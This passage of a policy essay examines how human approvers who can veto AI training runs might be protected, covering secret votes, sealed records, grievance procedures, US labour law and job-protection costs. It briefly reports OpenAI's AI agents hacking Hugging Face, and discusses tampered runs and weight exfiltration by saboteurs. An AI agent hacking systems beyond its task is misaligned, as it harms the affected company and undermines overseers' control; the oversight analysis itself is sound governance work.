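Naming reviewers might make them more careful. Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The Federal Reserve had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s, and members believed staff erased the tapes after preparing the minutes. In October 1993 the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for future meetings.

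*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) uses software that sorts text by topic to compare what members said before and after the change. Meetings became more scripted and less interactive, but the economy was also changing, so the paper focuses on differences between newer and more experienced members. Newer members should care more about how they look in public, because people know less about them.

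In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, newer members began to cover more topics and speak in more quantitative terms, which suggests they were preparing more. In the less scripted discussion of interest rates that followed, they interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. They also gained influence over which topics their colleagues discussed, so Hansen and colleagues think the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

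The conformity is more worrying in a group whose job is to object than it was at the Fed. Also, the Fed's members were thinking about what outsiders would read five years later, while an approver's manager could read a named veto the same afternoon. An AI company should try to keep the preparation without the conformity, for example by showing each reviewer's record to the third party but not to management.

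Formal votes changed too, but the cause is less clear. Calomiris (2020) reports that between 1957 and 2013 the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks cast 241 dissenting votes and the Fed's governors cast 208, but from 1994 onward the governors cast only four of the 76 dissents. Calomiris attributes the decline to members settling embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Publishing transcripts can't be the whole explanation, because the presidents' words also became public and they kept dissenting, though at a somewhat lower rate.

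After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, figure skating's international federation stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It hoped to disrupt deals between judges, but as Zitzewitz (2014) notes in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, the change also made it much harder for outsiders to monitor the judges. Secret vetoes would be less effective than secret marks at disrupting deals, because a run goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. A leader who had bribed a reviewer would therefore know, when the run went ahead, that the reviewer had kept the bargain.

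International courts have also had to choose whether to disclose how each judge voted. Governments can block a judge's reappointment, as the United States did in 2016 to a member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* summarizes Dunoff and Pollack's argument that such courts can fully achieve only two of three goals: independence, accountability and transparency. Judges who depend on governments for reappointment and publish their individual votes have reason to worry about how those governments will react. The EU's Court of Justice, whose judges serve renewable terms, keeps their votes secret.

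A court could instead publish the votes and make terms non-renewable. This would help AI approvers less, because a reviewer whose term ends usually goes back to work for the same leaders. As long as those leaders control reviewers' pay and promotion, there is a good case for hiding votes from them.

### The case for naming reviewers

The third party could hold reviewers accountable for bad vetoes without telling management who cast them. Accountability matters because a reviewer who skims a dataset and refuses it out of caution may delay the company by a week, and colleagues can't ask an anonymous reviewer what went wrong. The third party could compare each person's vetoes with the results of second reviews, and end the term of someone whose objections almost never hold up. Since each reviewer might cast only one veto every few years, the third party would also need other evidence, such as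 how often the reviewer catches deliberately corrupted datasets.

Anonymity also protects saboteurs. Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that the deniability that helps honest people make true accusations also helps malicious people make false ones. An employee working for a competitor could block run after run. But a malicious approval could let a tampered model through, which is worse than the delay caused by a malicious veto, so approvals need less secrecy and the company should know who gave them. However, if a vetoed run's file shows two signed approvals from a panel of three, the missing signature identifies the person who objected. The company should therefore see the names only when all three approve.

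A signature scheme like Fraser and Quaglia's could reveal a saboteur after a report, but somebody would have to decide which vetoes are malicious. A leader who wants a tampered run approved will call an inconvenient veto malicious, so the arbitrators should make that decision.

The hardest objection to answer is that anonymity can prevent an approver from proving retaliation. Under California's SB 53, an employee has to show that a report probably contributed to the dismissal. If vetoes are recorded without names, the company can argue that it didn't know who vetoed a run and so can't have retaliated. A leader who guesses correctly can punish the approver and still use that defence.

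The company could avoid this problem by protecting the whole panel. For a year after a veto, management would have to justify to the arbitrators any adverse action against any of the three members. This would also protect a reviewer whom a leader blamed by mistake, or all three if the leader punished the whole panel. With six vetoed runs a year, about half of a pool of 30 reviewers would be protected at any time. Garbling would extend the protection to nearly everyone, so the company might as well protect the whole pool in that case.

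### Sealed records that an approver can open

A sealed record lets an approver keep a veto secret and still prove it later. When the panel votes, each member's software creates a file containing the run's identifier, the vote, the reasons and a long random number. It puts the file's cryptographic hash in a permanent log beside the member's name. The hash doesn't reveal the vote, but it lets anyone who sees the file later check that nobody has changed it. Without the random number, a manager could guess the contents of a short file, calculate the hashes for "approve" and "veto", and see which one matched. Members who approve have to create a file too, because if only objectors did, having a file would identify them.

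Suppose a reviewer vetoes a run in March and gets a poor rating in December. The reviewer can open the file and show that they raised a specific technical objection nine months before the dispute began. The log would also prevent someone who approved the run from inventing a veto after getting a poor rating for other reasons.

However, if reviewers can open their files whenever they like, a leader can press them to do so. The leader might ask all three panel members to volunteer their files, and the compliant ones would agree. Park and Sealfon describe ring signatures that resist this pressure, because any member of the group can produce equally convincing evidence of having signed. But then an approver who did cast the veto can't prove it to an arbitrator.

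A company could get most of both benefits by encrypting the file so that opening it takes two keys, one held by the approver and one by the standing arbitration panel. The panel would use its key only in a private hearing on a dispute over adverse action. An approver pressured by a leader to show the file could then truthfully say that they can't. This works only if the software prevents the approver from keeping the random number or an unencrypted copy of the file.

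Opening the file proves how the approver voted, but not that the manager knew. The contract should therefore shift the burden of proof to the company once an approver has shown that they cast a veto. The arbitrators could also ask whether the manager had tried to find out who was on the panel or how its members voted.

An approver's complaint should not have to wait for a colleague to complain too. Information escrows hold a complaint until a second person makes one about the same manager. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that in teams where at least one worker would report sexual harassment through the garbled system, there was only an 8% chance that a second would too, so an escrow would have withheld most of those complaints. Likewise, a leader who needs one tampered run approved may have only one approver to punish, and a second complaint may never come.

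The approver's key also has to work after they leave. Companies often cut off a dismissed employee's access to their accounts and laptop the same day, so the approver should keep the key outside both, and the arbitrators should hold a copy of the encrypted file.

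## Giving approvers grievance rights as a group

An approver who can prove that they cast a veto still has to bring the complaint alone, against an employer with more lawyers and more time. A collective grievance right lets approvers complain together or through a representative. US labour law protects some joint action, but it may exclude approvers because they have the authority to stop a run. Staff at AI companies have acted together without any formal right, and in one case they helped reinstate a dismissed chief executive.

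### What a group adds to an individual complaint

Suppose a manager starts giving lower ratings to everyone who vetoes a run. Stopping this would be worth $20,000 to each of 40 approvers, and arbitration would cost $150,000. No approver would pay that alone, so nobody complains, although the group would gain $800,000. If all 40 share the cost, each pays $3,750.

Retaliation is also harder when many approvers complain together. A leader can dismiss one complainant and lose very little, but if 25 of the 40 approvers sign a complaint, dismissing them all would leave too few people to approve the company's runs, provided that the leader can't quickly appoint replacements. If an elected representative can file the complaint, nobody else has to sign it. This works well for a rule that affects everyone, such as a two-day limit on reviews, but a complaint about one person's rating will always identify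 that person.

A group can also compare cases that look unremarkable one at a time. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three safety and alignment researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the same week dispute the reasons it gave. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for an outside investigation into how OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, one of the outside investigators, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni reports a similar explanation. Jasmine Wang says the stated reason was opening an executive's email, and that IT had failed to remove access Wang once needed for work.

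The three say their dismissals frightened former colleagues. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and denied in an internal memo that it dismisses people for raising concerns. The company said it acted after a thorough investigation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. An arbitrator hearing the three cases together could at least require written reasons, find out whether the same executives made all three decisions, and check how the company had treated other staff who broke the same rules. The arbitrator would still have to judge each case separately, because an unfair dismissal of one researcher wouldn't excuse a real breach by another.

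### A procedure that ends within 30 days

No AI company is known to have a group grievance procedure for approvers. The procedure below adapts common features of union contracts to the standing panel of three arbitrators proposed earlier.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| File a grievance | An approver, a group of them, or their elected representative | 90 days after learning of the adverse action |
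| Pause the action | The company | On the day of filing |
| Give written reasons and the relevant records | The company | Day 5 |
| Meet to try to settle | Both sides | Day 10 |
| Hold a private hearing | The arbitrators | Day 20 |
| Rule | The arbitrators | Day 30 |

Anyone on the register of protected approvers should be able to file a grievance over any adverse action, or over a change that makes honest review harder for everyone, such as a shorter deadline. The representative could also file over a pattern, for example if six of the year's objectors had left. To do this, the representative would need regular figures from the company on approvers' pay, ratings and departures. Even a legal right to information can be slow to enforce, as the Boeing engineers' union found when it sought the report on its two members.

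The pause matters most for dismissals. If the company already needs prior authorization to dismiss an approver, the grievance procedure would mainly cover pay, ratings and assignments. Without that requirement, filing a grievance should keep the approver employed and in the approver role until the ruling. The exception for suspected theft or sabotage would still apply, but the company should suspend the approver on full pay, and the arbitrators should review the suspension within about three days.

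The arbitrators would rule only on how the company had treated its approvers. The independent board committee would still decide whether a dataset is safe enough. Otherwise, a team that disliked a veto could reopen it by starting a dispute with the reviewer, and three labour arbitrators would have to decide technical questions about reward functions.

### When US law protects acting together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees' "concerted activities", meaning actions they take together for their mutual aid or protection, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists dismissed for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. The National Labor Relations Board can order a company to reinstate employees dismissed for such activities and give them back pay.

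Two approvers who jointly complain that management is punishing objectors are probably acting concertedly, but one who refuses a dataset alone is probably just doing their job. A lone refusal does count as concerted if the employee reasonably and honestly invokes a right in a union contract, because the contract belongs to the whole group. The Supreme Court held this in *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), where a driver had refused to take out a truck with suspect brakes.

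The law generally doesn't protect employees who refuse part of their work while staying on the job. If approvers agreed to withhold every signature until the company reinstated a colleague, the company could probably dismiss them all. They would be safer walking out completely, or continuing to approve or refuse each run on technical grounds while they pursue a grievance.

### More authority can mean less protection

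These rights belong only to employees as the act defines them, and the definition excludes supervisors. Section 2(11) lists 12 powers over other employees, including hiring, disciplining, assigning and responsibly directing them. Any one of these powers makes someone a supervisor if they use it in the employer's interest and with independent judgment. The exclusion probably wouldn't apply to an approver who only examines datasets, because power over a run isn't power over other employees. It might apply to a senior approver who assigns reviews to colleagues and answers for their work.

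Managerial employees are a more serious problem. The act does not mention them, but the Supreme Court has held that it does not protect people who formulate and carry out their employer's policies. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Court ruled five to four that the university's full-time professors were managerial, because they effectively decided which courses to offer, how to teach and grade, and which students to admit. The labour board had argued that professors use independent professional judgment and do not act for management. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a university depends on that judgment to set its policies.

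An AI company could make the same argument about approvers, because its main product is models and approvers help decide which models it may train. Approvers could reply that their job is to check management, but that would do them little good, since independence did not help the professors either.

But approvers have a decent argument that they are not managers. The Court said that professionals are not managerial merely because they use judgment in their ordinary work, and it accepted earlier decisions that treated engineers leading project teams as employees. An approver who applies the company's data rules to one run looks more like those engineers than like a faculty that runs a university. Boeing's engineers are unionized even though some approve aircraft for the FAA, which suggests that sign-off authority alone need not exclude anyone. That is only an example of practice, though, and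 no court appears to have ruled on whether people who can veto a training run are managerial.

Each power that would make approvers more effective also raises the risk that they lose the law's protection. They look like employees if the board committee writes the review standards and can reverse a veto, but more like Yeshiva's professors if the 40 approvers write the standards and their vetoes are normally final. The company could keep them protected by giving them less authority, but that would weaken their check on training runs.

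It would be better to give approvers the authority they need and put equivalent protection in their contracts, including the contracts of supervisors and managerial staff. The company can't decide who is an employee under the act, but it can promise that its own grievance procedure will apply to approvers whether or not they are employees under the act.

### Model safety and working conditions

The law may not protect a complaint about a dangerous model, even from approvers who count as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may seek help outside their workplace to improve their situation, but said that some causes are too remote from their interests as employees to be protected. In 2004 the labour board ruled that the law did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline to report excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were acting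 for the patients and not to improve their own working conditions.

A complaint that a model might help someone build a weapon looks much like the nurses' report. Approvers could argue that a dangerous model threatens them along with everyone else, but a court would probably find this too remote. A complaint that management gives reviewers two days to check a month's work, or lowers their ratings for refusing to sign off, is about working conditions. Approvers therefore have a stronger claim to the act's protection if they describe how they are being treated as well as what is wrong with the model. Whistleblower laws such as SB 53 don't require a link to working conditions, but they have other limits.

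### The labour board after the June ruling

The board has been unreliable recently. It went nearly a year without enough members to decide cases, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), so an approver whose case came up on appeal in 2025 would have had to wait. Another firm, Butler Snow, dates the return of the board's quorum to 7 January 2026.

The Supreme Court ruled in June that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, but it did not decide whether the same is true of the labour board. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, thinks the reasoning very probably applies to the board too, though it notes that the board might claim an exception because it mostly judges disputes. The firm also expects that each new administration could now replace the board's majority at once. An approver could therefore file a charge with one board and get a decision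 from a very different one.

Republicans hold a three-to-one majority on the board. In an August memo, its general counsel, Crystal Carey, identified 13 precedents to change, according to Jackson Lewis, another employers' firm. The memo, reproduced by NLRB Research, includes *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), which widened the scope of concerted activity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). A narrower test could exclude, for example, an approver who speaks up in a meeting without first agreeing with colleagues to do so. Jackson Lewis notes that existing precedents apply until the board changes them.

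The board made its first reversal on 23 September, when it withdrew tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Some workers now avoid the board. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* describes student workers who withdrew their petition to deny the board a chance to overturn a 2016 decision that protects student unions. The first approvers to test their status would face a similar choice, because a loss would set a precedent binding approvers at every other company.

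### Union contract, staff committee or company promise

A union contract gives the strongest protection for an individual job. Most allow dismissal only for just cause, so the company normally has to convince an arbitrator that the employee knew the rule and broke it, that it investigated fairly and treated other employees the same way, and that the penalty fits the offence. Arbitrators can order reinstatement, which is hard to get under an individual contract, and courts rarely overturn their decisions.

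But the union usually controls the grievance. Under *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), it may drop a member's case as long as its decision is not arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. An approver whose veto annoyed most of the company might not want to depend on colleagues to pursue a grievance.

Unions are also rare in this field. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official figures showing that 3.7% of US workers in computer and mathematical jobs are unionized. Even after a union wins recognition, its first contract often takes more than a year to negotiate. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026 would send the parties to mediation after 90 days and then to binding arbitration, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The bill would not help approvers whom the law treats as managers, because a company has no duty to bargain with them.

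A staff-elected committee would be quicker to set up. In a 2025 open letter, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice asked for similar working groups of non-managers, with real influence over how the company uses AI and carries out AI-related layoffs. Works councils in Germany and France have a basis in law, but in the United States the National Labor Relations Act bars employers from dominating or financing an organization that deals with them over grievances or working conditions. The rule is meant to prevent fake unions. The National Labor Relations Board has allowed some committees that decide grievances themselves instead of negotiating over them. A representative who only brings cases to independent arbitrators may therefore be legally safer than a committee that bargains with management, though a company would need legal advice on this.

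A right that the company grants by contract can cover everyone, including managers, and could be in place within weeks. But the leaders it restrains may be able to withdraw it. The company should therefore put the right in each approver's contract and require both the independent directors and a majority of approvers, voting by secret ballot, to consent to any change.

This third option, with an elected representative and the standing arbitrators, seems the most practical for now. Staff could still form a union, and the company should not make them give up that right in exchange for this arrangement.

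### What AI staff have achieved together

The largest staff action at an AI company came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he was not consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the removal, also signed. OpenAI reversed the dismissal within days.

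The board had explained very little, and many of the staff believed it was destroying the company. They also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk. Whatever their motives, they helped defeat the only body with formal power over the chief executive. The names on their letter were not secret, and once more than nine in ten colleagues had signed, refusing was conspicuous. A group right for approvers could easily work the same way if it let a majority campaign for or against particular leaders.

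The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 was much smaller and supported more oversight. Thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies signed it, six of them anonymously. Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that they asked companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously. SB 53 later required large developers to provide an anonymous channel, though many other people had also asked for one. The letter could not bind any company, and more than two years later, Google DeepMind's contracts still barred researchers from ever disparaging the company, according to Steinhorn. The company began considering changes to the contracts after Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned, made the clause public.

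DeepMind's staff in London have gone furthest towards a formal collective right. Their campaign opposes military uses of the company's models. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members who voted at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition, and that more than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against a Pentagon deal. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) announced talks in May, but the talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to allow a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 people would be covered according to that article, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout.

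Separately, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions access to workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

The organizers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Steinhorn reports that management's lawyers say staff may bargain only over holiday pay and hours. UK law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, although a company can agree to more. Even if the staff win, they won't have a veto, because the project continues when an objector steps aside and somebody else does the work. An approver's refusal has to stop the run, because a right only to step aside could be worse than nothing. Everyone with doubts about a run would leave the panel, and the remaining reviewers would approve it.

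In July 2026, more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The letter supported more oversight of the industry but gave no employee new power to stop a run. It also hardly challenged the signatories' employers. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among those who signed.

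Informal pressure may have achieved more. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers, and it later backed an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes its positions to how fast its technology is advancing, and Curi notes that executives were also responding to safety incidents and public opinion.

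This influence depends on how hard the researchers are to replace. Curi describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, but an engineer who checks datasets probably has much less leverage. Obsolete, a publication about AI, argues that AI staff are automating their own work and will lose their leverage when they succeed. If so, approvers should get their rights in writing soon, because a contract signed now would still apply when the company needed them less.

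### Bargaining over vetoes, factions and delay

A group that can stop training runs could use that power to ask for money. Suppose delaying a large run costs $1 million a day. If 40 approvers withheld their signatures for ten days, the company would lose $10 million, so it would save money by paying each of them anything less than $250,000 to sign. A company leader could also offer the whole group a generous raise in return for a quicker, shallower review. The contract should therefore keep vetoes out of any negotiation. Representatives could bargain over pay, staffing and protection from retaliation, but they could not tell a reviewer how to decide, and each veto would still need technical reasons that the board committee could test.

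Factions are harder to prevent. If only 15 of the 40 approvers vote for a representative, eight of them can choose one, and a leader may have that many allies among the approvers. A representative chosen this way could ignore complaints from people the leader dislikes, so individual approvers need the right to file without the representative's agreement, and no representative should be able to withdraw someone else's case. A secret ballot would also help.

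Approvers should elect their own representative, even if a union represents the rest of the company. Letting other staff vote would not necessarily make the arrangement safer. In the invented company, approvers are 1.3% of the 3,000 staff, and their colleagues may care more about the share price than about a delayed run. A contributor to *Unions for AI safety?*, an online discussion, also points out that people seldom take collective action over harms that don't affect their own work.

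Some approvers would file weak grievances just to postpone a deserved dismissal. With a 30-day limit, the delay would cost about $33,000 in salary for someone earning $400,000 a year, and the arbitrators could reject an obviously baseless case at the first meeting. The training run would not have to wait, because other approvers could review it in the normal way. If the accused approver had already vetoed it, the board committee could examine that veto without waiting for the ruling on the dismissal.

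## What it costs to make many staff hard to dismiss

Postponing one deserved dismissal by 30 days would cost most AI companies little, but protecting a whole group has other drawbacks. Protected staff may work less hard, managers may give up on dismissing poor performers, and the company may reorganize more slowly and appoint people more cautiously. Approvers might also veto sound runs to protect their own jobs, or the protection might shield a saboteur. Economists have studied how job protection affects effort, hiring and productivity in banks, schools and whole states. They have hardly any evidence on needless vetoes or protected saboteurs, which could do an AI company more harm.

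### Whether protected people work less

A large Italian bank could dismiss new staff at will during their first 12 weeks, but after that the law protected them almost completely. Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and Employment Protection*, followed 858 recruits through their first year. The recruits missed 0.68% of their working time through illness during probation and 1.50% afterwards. Over a year of 240 working days, those rates equal about 1.6 and 3.6 days.

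The rise in absence was just as large after allowing for the season, the branch and any gradual trend. Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The effect of employment protection on worker effort*, argue that protection caused the rise, because absence would have increased more slowly if people had been learning how much of it their colleagues tolerated. Jacob (2010), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, reports that the men's absence rate more than tripled, with no comparable change among women.

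The bank's experience may exaggerate the cost. Ichino and Riphahn point out that it is easier to avoid absences for three months than for a whole career, and that people who come to work ill can infect their colleagues. They also found that German public employees whom the state could dismiss only for severe misconduct missed about 5.8% of working days, compared with 4.2% in private firms, after allowing for age, health and type of job. This is weaker evidence because it compares different people rather than the same people before and after a change.

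Jacob (2013) studied a change in the opposite direction in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort*. In 2004, Chicago's public schools and the teachers' union agreed that principals could dismiss teachers with less than five years' experience for any reason, without a hearing. Each February, a principal only had to tick "renew" or "non-renew" on a computer and indicate a reason. These teachers' annual absences fell by roughly 10% relative to those of tenured colleagues, who kept their protection. Jacob attributes most of the effect to changes in who was teaching. Young teachers without tenure made a little more effort, but the main cost of the old protection seems to have been that schools kept people who were often absent.

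Protection may also change how people reduce their effort. *Disaffection at Work* (2026), a survey experiment, gave employees different information about work. One version made them more willing to endorse openly doing less, particularly where job protection made this less risky. The experiment measured what people endorsed, which may differ from what they would do. Still, a manager can discuss an open refusal to do extra work more easily than effort that somebody is quietly withholding.

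None of these studies covers highly paid specialists. The effect on AI engineers may be smaller, because many could easily find another job and so already fear dismissal less. They also care about bonuses and shares, which the company could still link to the quality of their reviews, provided someone outside management measured it. On the other hand, careless reviewing is harder to detect than absence, because an approver can be at their desk all week and only skim the datasets.

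The most important factor is how much tampering a less careful reviewer would miss. In the earlier example of a pool of 30 with six compliant reviewers and panels of three, leaders had a 4.3% chance of getting a tampered run approved if independent reviewers missed tampering 20% of the time. If protection made reviewers careless enough to miss it 30% of the time, the chance would rise to 8.2%. But if leaders could increase the number of compliant reviewers to 12 without protection, their chance would be 13.2%, even with independent reviewers still missing only 20%. On these invented figures, protection is worth having unless it nearly doubles the miss rate, to about 39%.

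### How long it takes to remove a poor performer

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2015) found that removing a permanent US federal employee for poor performance can take six months to a year, and sometimes longer. The Fiscal Times' *It’s Nearly Impossible to Fire Bad Federal Workers* (2015) gives GAO's range as 170 to 370 days before any appeal. This includes a period for the employee to improve, which lasts 50 to 110 days on average according to Nextgov (2015). Appeals took another 243 days on average, so a contested case could last 14 to 20 months.

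These figures are more than ten years old, but the government still uses them. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for federal agencies, and the Merit Systems Protection Board cited them in *Promoting Employee Accountability* (2026), a proposal to speed up removals. One change would limit improvement periods to 30 days, according to Federal News Network's *Three proposed changes to the process to remove federal employees* (2026).

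Agencies rarely use the main procedure for poor performance. They dismissed only 280 people under it in 2013, and 45% of them appealed. Nextgov reports that employees won 3% of such appeals that year and agencies won 14%. The two sides settled 54%, and the board dismissed the rest. Since managers seldom lose outright, the time and effort probably deter them more than the risk of losing.

FedSmith's *Avoiding Action Equals Job Security* (2022) reports that agencies dismissed 4,040 tenured federal employees for performance or misconduct in fiscal year 2021, about a quarter of 1% of the total. Personnel chiefs told GAO that poor performers probably leave voluntarily more often than agencies dismiss them, so the low dismissal rate does not prove that agencies keep the rest. But managers do seem to avoid dealing with poor performance. In a 1999 survey, supervisors estimated that 3.7% of federal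 staff were poor performers, but agencies gave an unacceptable rating to only 0.3% of the staff they rated in 2003, according to GAO's *Poor Performers in the Federal Workplace* (2005).

Easier dismissal would solve only part of this problem. *Remedying Unacceptable Employee Performance in the Federal Civil Service* (2019), by the Merit Systems Protection Board's research office, concludes that poor performance has several causes and that agencies also need better recruitment, placement and supervision.

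An AI company could avoid much of the federal delay by giving its arbitrators 30 days to rule. A manager would still need time to collect evidence, and might never start a case. GAO found that supervisors hesitate because they lack training, worry about legal trouble or doubt that their superiors will support them. The company could depend less on managers by letting whoever tests approvers with deliberately corrupted datasets start a removal case against anyone who keeps missing them. That person would have less reason than a project manager to get rid of a strict approver.

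### Hiring, reorganization and innovation

From the 1970s onwards, US state courts adopted exceptions to at-will employment at different times, so economists can compare states that had just adopted an exception with states that had not. Under the implied-contract exception, an employer that has led its staff to expect dismissal only for good cause must keep to that. The good-faith exception forbids dismissals in bad faith, such as firing someone to avoid paying what they have earned. The public-policy exception protects people from dismissal for refusing to break the law or for acting in the public interest.

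*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found that the implied-contract exception reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. The other two exceptions had no robust effect on employment or wages. In the longer term, the implied-contract exception affected older and more educated workers more, and they are the most likely to sue. Approvers are more like these workers than the average worker.

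By Jacob's account, Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007) found that the good-faith exception seemed to reduce productivity, but they were cautious because the exception had no apparent effect on employment or wages. The implied-contract exception, which did affect employment, did not seem to affect productivity. Jacob also describes research by Martins (2009) on a Portuguese dismissal law that exempted small firms from many of its provisions. Sales per worker then grew faster in small firms than in large ones.

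The evidence on innovation, by contrast, suggests a benefit. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2012), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, found that adopting the good-faith exception increased the annual number of patents by 12.2% and citations to patents by 18.8%. The effect began about two years after adoption and was significant only in highly innovative industries. They argue that a company may dismiss people after their work succeeds to keep more of the profit, and that employees who fear this will attempt less. They cite two video game developers who sued Activision in 2010, alleging that it had dismissed them weeks before it owed them royalties on a hugely successful game. Activision countersued, accusing the two of trying to steal their studio from the company.

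Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2013), in *Labor Laws and Innovation*, found a similar benefit from changes in national dismissal laws, but not from other kinds of labour law. Acharya and colleagues found that the good-faith exception led to more new firms, while Autor, Kerr and Kugler found that protection from dismissal reduced the number.

Neither result applies directly to a few dozen reviewers. The state exceptions mostly gave dismissed workers a right to sue, which protects them much less than requiring permission before a dismissal, and patents don't measure the quality of a review. But the argument about innovation roughly applies to approvers too. An approver who fears punishment for being wrong may not spend a week on a suspicion that will probably come to nothing, even though a few of those suspicions would uncover real tampering.

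A 1.7% fall in employment matters little in a group of 60, where it amounts to one person. A more likely problem is that the company becomes too cautious about whom it appoints, and prefers long-serving staff who have never annoyed anyone. A trial period would help. Candidates could spend six months reviewing alongside a panel without a vote, while somebody outside management compared their findings with the panel's. They would have no veto, so leaders could not punish them for using one. The company would need to make sure that somebody decides whether to appoint each candidate when the trial ends, because federal supervisors often let probation run out without noticing, according to GAO.

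Protecting reviewers from dismissal slows reorganization less if they serve fixed terms. If terms lasted three years and better tools cut the number of reviewers a company needed from 60 to 40, it could leave the 20 seats that came free that year unfilled and dismiss nobody. Leaders might also shrink the pool to make it easier to control, so the independent directors should have to approve any reduction.

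### Vetoes as job insurance

Suppose an approver has done poor work all year and expects to be dismissed in December. If they veto a run in November, the dismissal will look like retaliation, and the manager may decide to wait. In the earlier example, dismissal could cost an approver $3.2 million in pay and shares. A veto that cut the chance of dismissal from 50% to 30% would be worth $640,000 to that approver, even if nothing was wrong with the run.

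This incentive is strongest if only people who object get protection. If everyone in the pool has the same protection regardless of how they vote, an approver gains much less from a needless veto, but could still argue that the company was punishing the veto. The arbitrators could respond by giving more weight to evidence of poor work that the manager recorded before the company drew the panel, when neither the manager nor the company knew who would review the run. Letting approvers keep their unvested shares after a dismissal would also help, because they would have less to lose.

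The employment studies do not measure how often approvers would veto a run to protect their own jobs. If three approvers a year each did so once, they would add three vetoes to the dozen or so mistaken ones that a company with 200 reviews might expect anyway. Approvers without protection are tempted instead to approve whatever keeps them employed. Since approving a tampered run is usually much worse than delaying a sound one, a few self-protective vetoes seem acceptable.

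### A budget for 60 approvers

Suppose a company has 60 approvers, who each cost it $1 million a year in salary, shares and overheads. It would normally dismiss 5% of them a year, or three people, but protection delays each dismissal by six months. If those three do nothing useful in the meantime, the delay costs 3 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $1.5 million a year. This table shows how that cost changes with the size of the group and the length of the delay.

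| Protected staff | Dismissals a year | One-month delay | Six-month delay | 18-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | $0.25 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 600 | 30 | $2.5 million | $15 million | $45 million |

Most of these figures are probably too high. Even a poor performer usually does some useful work, and a rate of 5% is 20 times the federal rate. The other 540 people in the larger group might also cost less. If they cost $500,000 each on average, a six-month delay for all 600 would cost $8.25 million.

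Some costs are missing from the table, though. Three arbitrations at $150,000 each would add $450,000. The guarantee on unvested shares could cost much more than the delay. With the pay and shares in the earlier example, it would cost up to $9.6 million for three people, unless the arbitrators found serious misconduct.

Cases that managers never bring could also cost more than the delay. Suppose managers find the procedure so tiresome that they don't bring one of the three cases each year, and each of those people stays another four years. After a few years, the company would always have four such people in the pool, costing $4 million a year in total. A simple procedure that managers will use therefore matters more than saving a few weeks on each case.

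Even so, the direct expense may not be the main cost. If delaying a large run costs $1 million a day, one needless veto that takes two days to resolve costs more than a year's worth of six-month delays in dismissing people. Poor approvers would also keep approving runs while they waited to be dismissed. With 200 three-person panels a year, each of the 60 members would carry out about ten reviews, so three people waiting six months for dismissal would do about 15 in total. The company could take them off panels while their cases continued, but leaders could misuse the same power against people who object.

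### When a protected approver is the saboteur

If monitoring software showed an approver's account copying model weights to an outside server, even a hearing within three days would come too late, because the copying might take only hours.

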